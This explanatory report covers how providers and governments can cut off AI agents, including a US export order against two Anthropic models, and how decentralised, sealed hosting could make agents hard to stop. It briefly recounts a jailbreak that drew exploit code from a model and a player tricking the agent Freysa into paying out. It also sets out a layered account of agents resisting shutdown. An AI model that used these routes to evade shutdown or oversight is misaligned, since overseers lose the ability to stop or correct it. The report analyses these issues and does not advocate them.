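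Publicity can also make recovery look faster than it usually is. Suppose a provider wrongly suspends 1,000 customers a year. Ten of them attract attention and get their accounts back in a day, while the other 990 wait two weeks. The average wait is

(10 × 1 + 990 × 14) / 1,000 ≈ 13.9 days

but anyone who relied on press reports would put it at one day. The numbers are invented. The bias can also run the other way, because journalists prefer cases with a great deal of damage, so a typical suspension may affect fewer people than Railway's did.

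Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. In January, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gave a total of 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year, so the number grew almost eightfold. The figures do not separate the possible causes, such as more users, stricter detection or a wave of fake accounts.

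About 3.5% of the bans led to an appeal, if the appeals all concerned bans from the same six months, and about 10.6% of the appeals succeeded. These figures allow a rough range for the share of bans that were mistaken:

- If every wrongly banned customer appealed and won, the share is 42,000 / 11.4 million, or about 0.4%.
- If customers who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the share is about 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts.

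The truth probably lies between the two. Innocent customers have more reason to appeal than people who run thousands of fake accounts, but some will not know how or will not bother. Anthropic's reviewers can also reject valid appeals or grant invalid ones, and some appeals may still have been open when Anthropic counted them.

Even the lower figure means about 230 mistaken bans a day, and almost none of them reach the press. Those that do can involve whole businesses. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Anthropic had banned corporate accounts without warning.

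Anthropic's totals do not separate spammers' throwaway accounts from companies' agents, and they do not include the reasons for the bans or how long successful appeals took. They would also exclude cases like Windsurf's, because Anthropic reduced that company's supply without banning it. No cloud or model provider is known to publish figures that cover all of this.

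## Can a government use a provider to switch agents off?

A government can stop an agent by giving an order to a company the agent depends on, without having to find the machine it runs on. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, a model provider, to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer in the world. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

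### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and did not detail the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

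The concern was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane reports that researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code that demonstrated how to exploit them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's investors and cloud providers.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find.

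Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to Just Security, Commerce has regularly used these letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes this one as requiring a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

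Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended access for everyone. If a service had 50 million users who were foreign nationals, even a check that wrongly passed only 0.1% of them would let 50,000 people through.

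Agents make screening even harder because their requests identify the paying account but not the person who will read the result. A single agent at an American company may work for staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig warned that indirect use could also count as an export, for example when a company's systems automatically pass a foreign employee's request to the model.

### What happened to agents built on the models

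Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. An agent set to use Fable 5 would have failed at its next request unless its harness could switch to another model. Some owners may not have known they depended on it, because some products adopt the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for model names, aliases and fallback rules that still led to the suspended models, and to check whether outside vendors' tools used them. It also warned that an agent's owner might have to review data handling, promises to customers and industry rules before moving the work to another model.

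Buying the model from more than one cloud provider did not protect customers, because the order applied to the model itself. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry all had to have their access restored afterwards. A second model would have helped, ideally one from a different company, since Commerce could have named all of Anthropic's models as easily as two.

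The controls lasted 18 days (432 hours), about ten times the 44 hours a year that an agent might lose to ordinary faults. Spencer Fane points out that customers' contracts often had no suitable remedy. An 18-day suspension is much longer than the outages providers usually give credits for, but it may be too short to let a customer end the contract.

### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. About two weeks after the first letter, it let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

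In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic promised to give the government access to frontier models before release and to set aside computing power for joint research.

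Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Commerce's letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and the detailed terms of the commitments are secret. An agent's owner therefore has little basis for judging how likely another suspension is.

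The government can also influence access without a formal order. After a government request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. But Spencer Fane argues that a company that has seen a competitor's product withdrawn in an evening will treat a voluntary request as compulsory.

### Was access to the model an export?

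Commerce's authority depended on whether a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model does not count, because the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code and a user never sees the model's parameters or code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

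Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access begins to look like a transfer. The essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. The deemed export rule explicitly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from one to its source code.

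Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the order more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might qualify as technology. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

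The legal provisions cited in the letter were also an awkward fit for the controls. Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and customers regained access to the models through a negotiation that did not include them.

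The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believed foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the evidence later. Anthropic's new classifier gives this view some support, since the company found something it could fix.

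The evidence on the danger favours Anthropic. Its tests showed that weaker models could reproduce the results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, the Miami Herald reported. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the reason for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in law.

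### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in court with another part of the US government. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had told its suppliers to stop using Claude.

The dispute began over Anthropic's usage policy, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. A government may therefore try to make a provider keep a service running as well as switch it off.

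Three days later President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If they had followed the announcement literally, they would have had to stop renting machines to Anthropic, and Claude agents with no connection to the military would have stopped too.

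Hegseth's formal designation on 3 March was narrower. It invoked two laws, known as sections 3252 and 4713. Section 3252 lets the department exclude a supplier from its national security systems, even if the product would reach them through another contractor. A defence contractor that runs an agent on Claude would have to replace the model for that work, but the law doesn't let the department control what the contractor uses for other customers. The department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Commerce later gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, although it was responding to what it regarded as an immediate danger.

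Civilian agencies moved faster than the military. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Department of Homeland Security gave instructions to block Anthropic's tools at its firewall. These agencies stopped their own use of Claude without needing Anthropic's help.

A Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found no evidence for this. Once Anthropic had handed the model over to the Pentagon or its contractor, the company could not alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. It is rare for the maker of a closed model to have no power to override it.

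Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that section 3252 did not authorise Hegseth's wider boycott. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and had discussed using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court reached the opposite result on section 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar it from defence work.

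The majority held that a supplier can be a risk even without a hostile motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that this would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, sees a threat to ordinary licensing terms, because an acceptable use policy could in effect count against any provider that sells to the Pentagon.

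Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

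### Europe and the court prosecutor's email

European governments worried about an American off switch well before Commerce used one. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Such sanctions forbid American companies to serve the person named. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

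Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both claims can be true, because the court kept its services while one official lost an account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court during the process that led to the official's "disconnection", a wording that left open who had disconnected the account. The ICC later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

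Sanctions against one person would also affect that person's agents. An owner on the US sanctions list could not lawfully buy computing or model access from any American provider, so a second American provider would not work as a backup.

European sanctions can also lead a provider to cut off a customer outside Europe. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its services within days.

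In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. How much the first promise protects customers depends on whether a judge freezes the order during the case. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the appeals court refused to do so, and its decision came more than six months after Anthropic sued. The Commerce Department's order gave Anthropic no time to go to court before it had to comply.

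### What sovereign clouds leave exposed

Cloud providers now offer "sovereign" services designed to reduce foreign control. These services address the risk that a foreign government reads a customer's data and the separate risk that it has the service cut off. Encrypting the data with keys that only the customer holds can reduce the first risk but not the second.

The table compares three kinds of sovereign cloud.

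| Kind of cloud | Owner | Staff | Software updates | AI chips | Remaining route for a US cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own, such as AWS European Sovereign Cloud | US parent, through German companies | EU residents | From the US parent, with a copy of the source code for emergencies | US designs | Order the parent to close accounts or stop updates |
| European company using a hyperscaler's software, such as Bleu or S3NS | European companies in control | European | From Microsoft (Bleu) or Google (S3NS) | US designs | Stop the software licence and updates |
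| European-owned, such as OVHcloud, Scaleway or STACKIT | European | Mostly European | Much of it open source, with some US products | US designs | Restrict chips and US software, or sanction the cloud provider |

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. It is separate from other AWS regions, and AWS says it could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world. That makes it harder to shut down from Seattle, but Amazon still owns the German companies that run it. If the US government ordered Amazon to close a customer's account, the managers in Germany might have to choose between their parent company's instructions and European law. The outcome would depend on their choice and on how large a penalty Amazon was willing to accept in the United States.

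Bleu belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, and Thales controls S3NS, so an American court would have less power over either provider. Both still rely on software from a hyperscaler, which a US export order could block. Their machines would keep running at first, but they would become less secure over time without security updates, and engineers who did not write the software would have to maintain it. An agent's owner would probably have weeks or months to move it, compared with the hours that Anthropic's customers had.

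A European-owned provider has no American parent and uses much less American software, but it can still face legal orders from other countries. In 2025 a Canadian court ordered OVHcloud, which has a subsidiary in Canada, to hand over data stored outside the country. European cloud providers are also small. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that they held about 15% of their home market, so if a hyperscaler had to leave, they could not quickly take on all its customers.

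All three kinds of cloud use AI chips designed mainly by American companies. The US government could refuse export licences for new chips, but this would cut service more slowly than the other methods because chips already installed would still work. An agent would keep running while its cloud provider struggled to expand or replace broken machines. US rules on who may rent chips could further limit the agent's choice of provider.

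None of these arrangements protects an agent that calls a closed American model. On 12 June, an agent in Paris on a French-owned server run by French staff would have lost Fable 5 at the same moment as an agent on AWS in Virginia. A copy of the model in a European data centre would probably not have helped, because Commerce's order also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another. To keep the agent running, its owner would have needed a model from a European company such as Mistral, or an open-weight model already downloaded to the server.

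### The EU's planned legislation

In April 2025 the European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, but later postponed the proposal to 2026. Its stated aims included at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and setting common rules for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Extra capacity would not by itself reduce American control, because hyperscalers could build much of it and fill it with American chips. Buying rules could do more, because governments are large customers and could give European providers the steady income they need to grow. Existing EU rights to switch provider make it cheaper to leave before a cut-off, but they do not keep a service running during one.

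The effect of such rules would depend heavily on how they define sovereignty. In October 2025 the Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases that scores providers on eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20%, and strategic control, operations and technology count for 15% each. Exposure to foreign law is part of an objective worth 10%, so a provider that scored zero on that objective and full marks elsewhere would still get 90%, even though foreign law was all Commerce needed to stop Fable 5. To prevent this, the Commission can set a minimum level for each objective and reject any provider below it. A strict minimum on foreign law would shut out the hyperscalers' own sovereign clouds, and an equally strict one on supply chain might leave no bidders, because European cloud providers also buy American chips.

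## Can agents be hosted where no single provider can stop them?

An agent's owner can avoid depending on a single provider by self-hosting, which means running an open-weight model on a machine they control. They can also use decentralised hosting, where the agent runs on machines owned by many independent parties and a shared protocol, rather than one company, matches jobs to machines. Self-hosting removes providers' override power, but the strongest open-weight model needs a server that costs about €600,000. Decentralised hosting has a lower upfront cost, but it spreads override power among more parties and does not eliminate it.

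### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its parameters in memory. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, a guide from the cloud provider DigitalOcean, estimates the space like this:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A trillion parameters at 4 bits, or half a byte, each need 500 gigabytes (GB).

| Model size | Half a byte each | One byte each | Two bytes each |
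|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 30 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 2,000 GB |
| 1.1 trillion (Amazon's Ergo) | 550 GB | 1,100 GB | 2,200 GB |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro) | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 5,600 GB |

A good laptop can hold the smallest of these models, but not the others. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but rounds its value, which usually makes a model somewhat worse. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, avoided most of this loss by training Kimi K3 with 4-bit rounding already in place. Its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with further training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

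The formula gives a minimum. Kimi K3's files take up 1,561 GB, about 160 GB more than the formula gives, according to the compute marketplace Spheron (2026). Dugan estimates that a single user needs another 60 to 75 GB for the conversation and the calculations. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 GB of memory, slightly too little for the files alone, so the owner needs eight B300s, which have more memory.

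Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. This makes it fast for its size but does not save memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

### What self-hosting costs

A server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs probably costs €600,000 to €650,000 before tax, according to *Pyramid AI-Server HGX B300 mit acht Blackwell-Ultra-GPUs* (Fröhlich and Neiss, 2026). Its power supplies can deliver 19.2 kilowatts, so at full load it could use as much electricity as about 15 American homes. Nvidia must also approve each project before the manufacturer can deliver the server, so a buyer who wants to be independent of providers still needs Nvidia's consent. Even a signed contract may not fix the price, since some server makers have raised prices by up to 45% months after signing, according to *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026).

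HP sells a desktop machine with 748 GB of memory from $132,000 (Leong, 2026, *HP ZGX Fury Packs 748GB RAM And NVIDIA GB300 Starting At $132,000*). It could hold Ergo if each parameter were stored in half a byte. But only 252 GB is fast memory attached to the AI chip, so more than half of the model would be in slower memory and each step would take the agent longer.

Renting a server avoids the purchase but again leaves the agent dependent on a cloud provider that can override it. Dugan puts the rent for the cheapest suitable machine, which has eight AMD chips, at about $27,800 a month. Buying the Nvidia server costs roughly as much as two years of that rent.

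For one agent, paying per token is far cheaper than either. Take the agent that reads 20 million tokens a day, 90% of them from the cache, and writes 1 million. Moonshot charges $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, so the daily bill on Kimi K3 is

2 × $3 + 18 × $0.30 + 1 × $15 = $26.40

That comes to $792 for 30 days. An owner would need about 35 such agents before renting the whole machine became cheaper, provided the machine could keep up with all of them. Dugan reaches a similar figure of about 40 heavy users.

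Self-hosting the largest models therefore suits companies with dozens of busy agents, or owners who will pay a lot for control. For everyone else, the main benefit of open weights is a choice of model providers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could sell access to the same model.

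### How far open-weight models lag behind

An owner who switches to an open-weight model gives up some capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. It takes the leading open-weight models' scores on an index that combines many tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

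Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public questions, so the private tests may better predict performance on unfamiliar work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on agent tasks are mixed. It completed 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. But it came only 13th in Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in real users' sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

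Even so, an owner loses much less by switching to an open-weight model than in 2023. That year, the open-weight Llama 2 had a combined score of 39.9 on four tests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The gap will stay small only if companies such as Moonshot and Amazon keep publishing their best models. They can stop at any time, although they cannot take back copies already downloaded.

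### How a compute marketplace works

Decentralised hosting networks let people who own computers rent them to strangers. They record offers and payments on a blockchain and use smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain and carry out an agreement automatically. In the design that Xu (2026) proposes in *The Agent Economy*, a rental goes roughly like this:

1. A machine's owner registers it, listing its chips, its free hours and its price.
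2. A customer, or an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, bids for a machine.
3. A smart contract assigns a machine to the job and holds the payment.
4. The machine does the work, and the contract pays its owner.

Some networks use reverse auctions. On Akash, one of the older networks, the customer describes a job and machine owners compete to offer the lowest price.

Suppose a customer wants to run Kimi K3 and will pay up to $60 an hour. A machine with eight H100s would cost about $18 an hour at Spheron's rates, but its 640 GB of memory is too little for the model. Eight B300s have enough, and Spheron offered them at $53.92 an hour on 12 November 2026.

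Few people own such a machine, and the network can't easily build one out of many small ones. Running a model of this size requires splitting each layer's calculations across several chips, which must exchange results constantly. In the server that Fröhlich and Neiss describe, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. A fast home connection of one gigabit a second is about 14,000 times slower. The largest models therefore need machines in data centres even on a decentralised network, though a harness or a small model can run almost anywhere.

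The owner of each machine can still switch it off, so the customer is safer than with one cloud provider only if another suitable machine is free. Akash plans to let customers reserve capacity through forward contracts, according to Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026).

### Prices, capacity and use

The table shows what one AI chip costs per hour. The companies that rent out the chips supplied all the rental prices themselves.

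| Chip and seller | Price or cost per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, Spheron, can be interrupted | $2.20 | Spheron, November 2026 |
| Nvidia B300, Spheron, can be interrupted | $6.74 | Spheron, November 2026 |
| AMD MI350X, DigitalOcean, reserved | $4.76 | Dugan, July 2026 |
| Nvidia B300, a hyperscaler's own cost | $2.26 | SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*, July 2026 |

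The last row is what a hyperscaler pays to own and run a B300, not what it charges. Fluence, which runs a decentralised network, found that hyperscalers' list prices were nearly twice those of specialised GPU clouds (NewsBTC, *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds*, 2026). Fluence benefits from that comparison, and large customers rarely pay list prices. Hyperscalers' low costs also let them cut prices if decentralised networks start taking their customers.

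Reliable figures for capacity and use are scarcer. Akash, io.net and similar networks publish their own counts of machines and jobs, but outsiders can't easily check them. If a network rewards owners for connecting machines, the owners have a reason to exaggerate what they connect. Payments on a public blockchain are easier to verify, though an owner could rent their own machine to make it look busy.

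The networks are small next to centralised clouds. CoreWeave, which has about 2% of the cloud market, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). At Spheron's price, that much money would rent about 750,000 H100s for the whole quarter. No decentralised network is known to have a business close to that size. If a hyperscaler cut off a large group of agents, the networks could host some of them but probably not most.

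### What a trusted execution environment guarantees

If an agent runs on a machine rented from a stranger, the stranger could read its files or steal its money. Large cloud providers solve this problem mainly with contracts and reputation, but many networks address it by offering trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor. The agent can create its wallet's secret key inside one, so neither the machine's owner nor the person who launched the agent ever has a copy.

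Outsiders check the arrangement through remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about what it is running. According to Xu, this can prove that the code matches a published fingerprint, that the sealed environment is genuine, and that the secrets have not leaked.

Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. If a published harness prompts a model to earn as much as it can, the chip's attestation can confirm that this harness is running, but not what the model will do.

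The proof that secrets have not leaked depends on the seal, which the machine's owner may be able to break. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company showed that someone with physical access could extract keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed environments with equipment costing less than $1,000. An owner who did this to a machine running an agent could take over the agent's wallet. Networks that rent machines from strangers are especially exposed because they can't control who has physical access to the hardware.

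### Hu and Rong's six layers

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the fullest account of how these technologies could make an agent hard to stop. It defines sovereignty narrowly: an agent is sovereign if no single party can, in practice, end its existence. An agent that acts for weeks on AWS without instructions is autonomous but not sovereign, because AWS can switch it off. A simple program with fixed rules could be much harder to stop if it ran on a blockchain.

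They divide what such an agent runs on into six layers and argue that each layer makes it harder for outsiders to stop the agent or hold anyone responsible for it.

| Layer | What it does | Why it resists a cut-off | Why its operators do not answer for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical network | Carries data through cables and data centres | Has many alternative routes | They carry traffic without judging it |
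| Internet protocol | Directs data between networks | Can send data around a blocked route | They do not see inside encrypted messages |
| Blockchain | Records payments and runs smart contracts | Needs wide agreement to change | They process valid transactions whatever the purpose |
| Compute marketplace | Finds and pays for machines | Has many independent machine owners | They cannot see what a sealed job does |
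| Trusted execution environment | Hides the agent's code and keys | Stops the machine's owner altering the agent | The chip maker has no remote access |
| Agent | Chooses and carries out actions | Holds its own keys | It is not a legal person |

Hu and Rong call how strongly these systems resist intervention or collapse "infrastructural hardness". Six properties increase it: many separate machines, keys that only the agent holds, rules that no one party can change, enough money to survive the loss of a provider, code that nobody can alter, and past choices that are difficult to reverse. The same agent can therefore be easy or hard to stop depending on where it runs, regardless of how intelligent it is.

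However, Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent is vulnerable to a failure at any layer. An agent that needs all six layers is only as hard to stop as the weakest one it cannot replace. A thousand spare machines will not help if they all take payment through one blockchain and it stops working. Solana, the blockchain that Spore.fun relies on, stopped for about five hours in February 2024, until its operators agreed on a restart.

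### Spore.fun, Truth Terminal and Freysa

Hu and Rong compare three projects to show that an agent can be hard to stop in one respect and easy in another.

They consider Spore.fun close to the maximum. Its agents keep their keys in trusted execution environments on the Phala network and use smart contracts on Solana. Each agent raises money by issuing its own cryptocurrency token and can create new agents. The people who launch an agent cannot shut it down on their own or read its keys.

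But some of Spore.fun's agents have died out. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites an earlier study of the project that recorded both survival and extinction under market pressure. So although no single party could order an agent to stop, many parties together could end it by not buying its token.

Truth Terminal, created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, was much easier to stop. Its provocative posts on X made it famous, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Supporters then launched a token associated with it, which briefly reached a total value of $1 billion. X could have ended its public activity by suspending one account, even if nobody could take its money.

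Freysa's independence was much narrower. The agent guarded a pot of prize money, and players paid to try to talk it into handing the money over. Under the game's rules, no human could overrule its decision. In November 2024 a player won about $47,000 by persuading the agent that its function for sending money was for receiving it. An agent that nobody can override can still be manipulated by strangers, and there may be nobody who can undo the result.

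### What such agents still depend on

No single party can be sure of stopping every copy of these agents, but several parties can each take away something an agent needs, so it is too strong to say that nobody can stop them.

| What the agent needs | Who could intervene | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, Intel or AMD | Existing chips keep working, but the maker can refuse new sales or stop vouching for a sealed environment |
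| Data centres and networks | Machine owners, power companies and network operators | The agent stops unless it has another machine |
| A model | The model provider, if a company hosts it | The next step fails, while a downloaded model keeps working but becomes outdated |
| A compute marketplace | Developers and token holders, acting together | The rules or payment system change |
| A valuable token | Buyers and sellers | The agent can no longer pay its bills |
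| Exchanges and stablecoins | The companies that run them | The agent can't convert or spend some of its funds |
| Social platforms | X and similar companies | The agent loses its audience, and perhaps its income |

Token holders can fundamentally change a network. In autumn 2026, Akash's token holders voted overwhelmingly to move the network from its own blockchain to Solana (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). A customer who had chosen Akash partly for its separate blockchain would have to accept the decision or leave. Daodu reports that the tokens of the last two projects to make a similar move fell by more than 80%, though other causes may have contributed.

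A fall like that matters most to an agent that avoids model providers, because its higher costs make it much more dependent on its token. Suppose an agent has $50,000 in a single token. The eight-chip machine costs $27,800 a month, so the money would last about 54 days, or 11 days after an 80% fall. If the agent instead paid Moonshot $792 a month for the same model, the money would last more than five years, or about a year after the fall.

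Hu and Fangting point out that anyone can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain by adding money to its wallet, even decades later. That works for the wallet and smart contracts, but the agent might not get its memory back if the memory was stored only on a rented machine.

Validators, who process a blockchain's transactions, can also censor some of them without breaking its rules, although Hu and Rong write that they cannot. In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Within months, most new blocks on Ethereum left out transactions that involved it. These transactions still went through because some validators continued to accept them, but they took longer. Circle, which issues the dollar-linked currency USDC, froze coins at the sanctioned addresses, and their holders had no way around the freeze.

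Reversing an action on a blockchain is harder than delaying it. After an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO in 2016, Ethereum's community could undo the damage only by changing the whole network's history. Some members refused, and the network split in two. Hu and Fangting cite the case as evidence that even one contract is hard to halt.

Some decentralised services also rely on large cloud providers without their users knowing, as MetaMask's users found during the AWS outage of October 2025.

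### Freedom from cut-offs or an agent nobody answers for?

Supporters argue that agents need somewhere to run without a company's permission. Xu points out that an agent cannot open a bank account because it has no legal identity. A card payment also typically carries a fee of at least 30 cents, 300 times the price of a service that costs a tenth of a cent. A blockchain lets any program with a key hold money and make payments this small.

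Providers' mistakes also strengthen their case. Google suspended Railway without warning, and Commerce's order took Fable 5 away from customers who had done nothing wrong. A decentralised network would not have restored Fable 5, which only Anthropic could supply, but an agent that could move between machines might have survived a suspension like Railway's.

Critics reply that protecting an agent from arbitrary interference also blocks justified interference. Hu and Rong argue that no one ends up responsible, because the operator of each layer can reasonably point to another. Regulators usually compel an identified company to act, but here the machine's owner can't see what the agent is doing and the person who launched it can't stop it. Auditors can't inspect the agent either, because its environment is sealed to prevent theft.

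Hu and Fangting consider what happens to an agent when its owner dies or loses the keys. They call such agents feral and compare them to free-ranging cats, which kill more than a billion birds a year in the United States because they hunt well. An agent that is good at making money could similarly do harm without malfunctioning.

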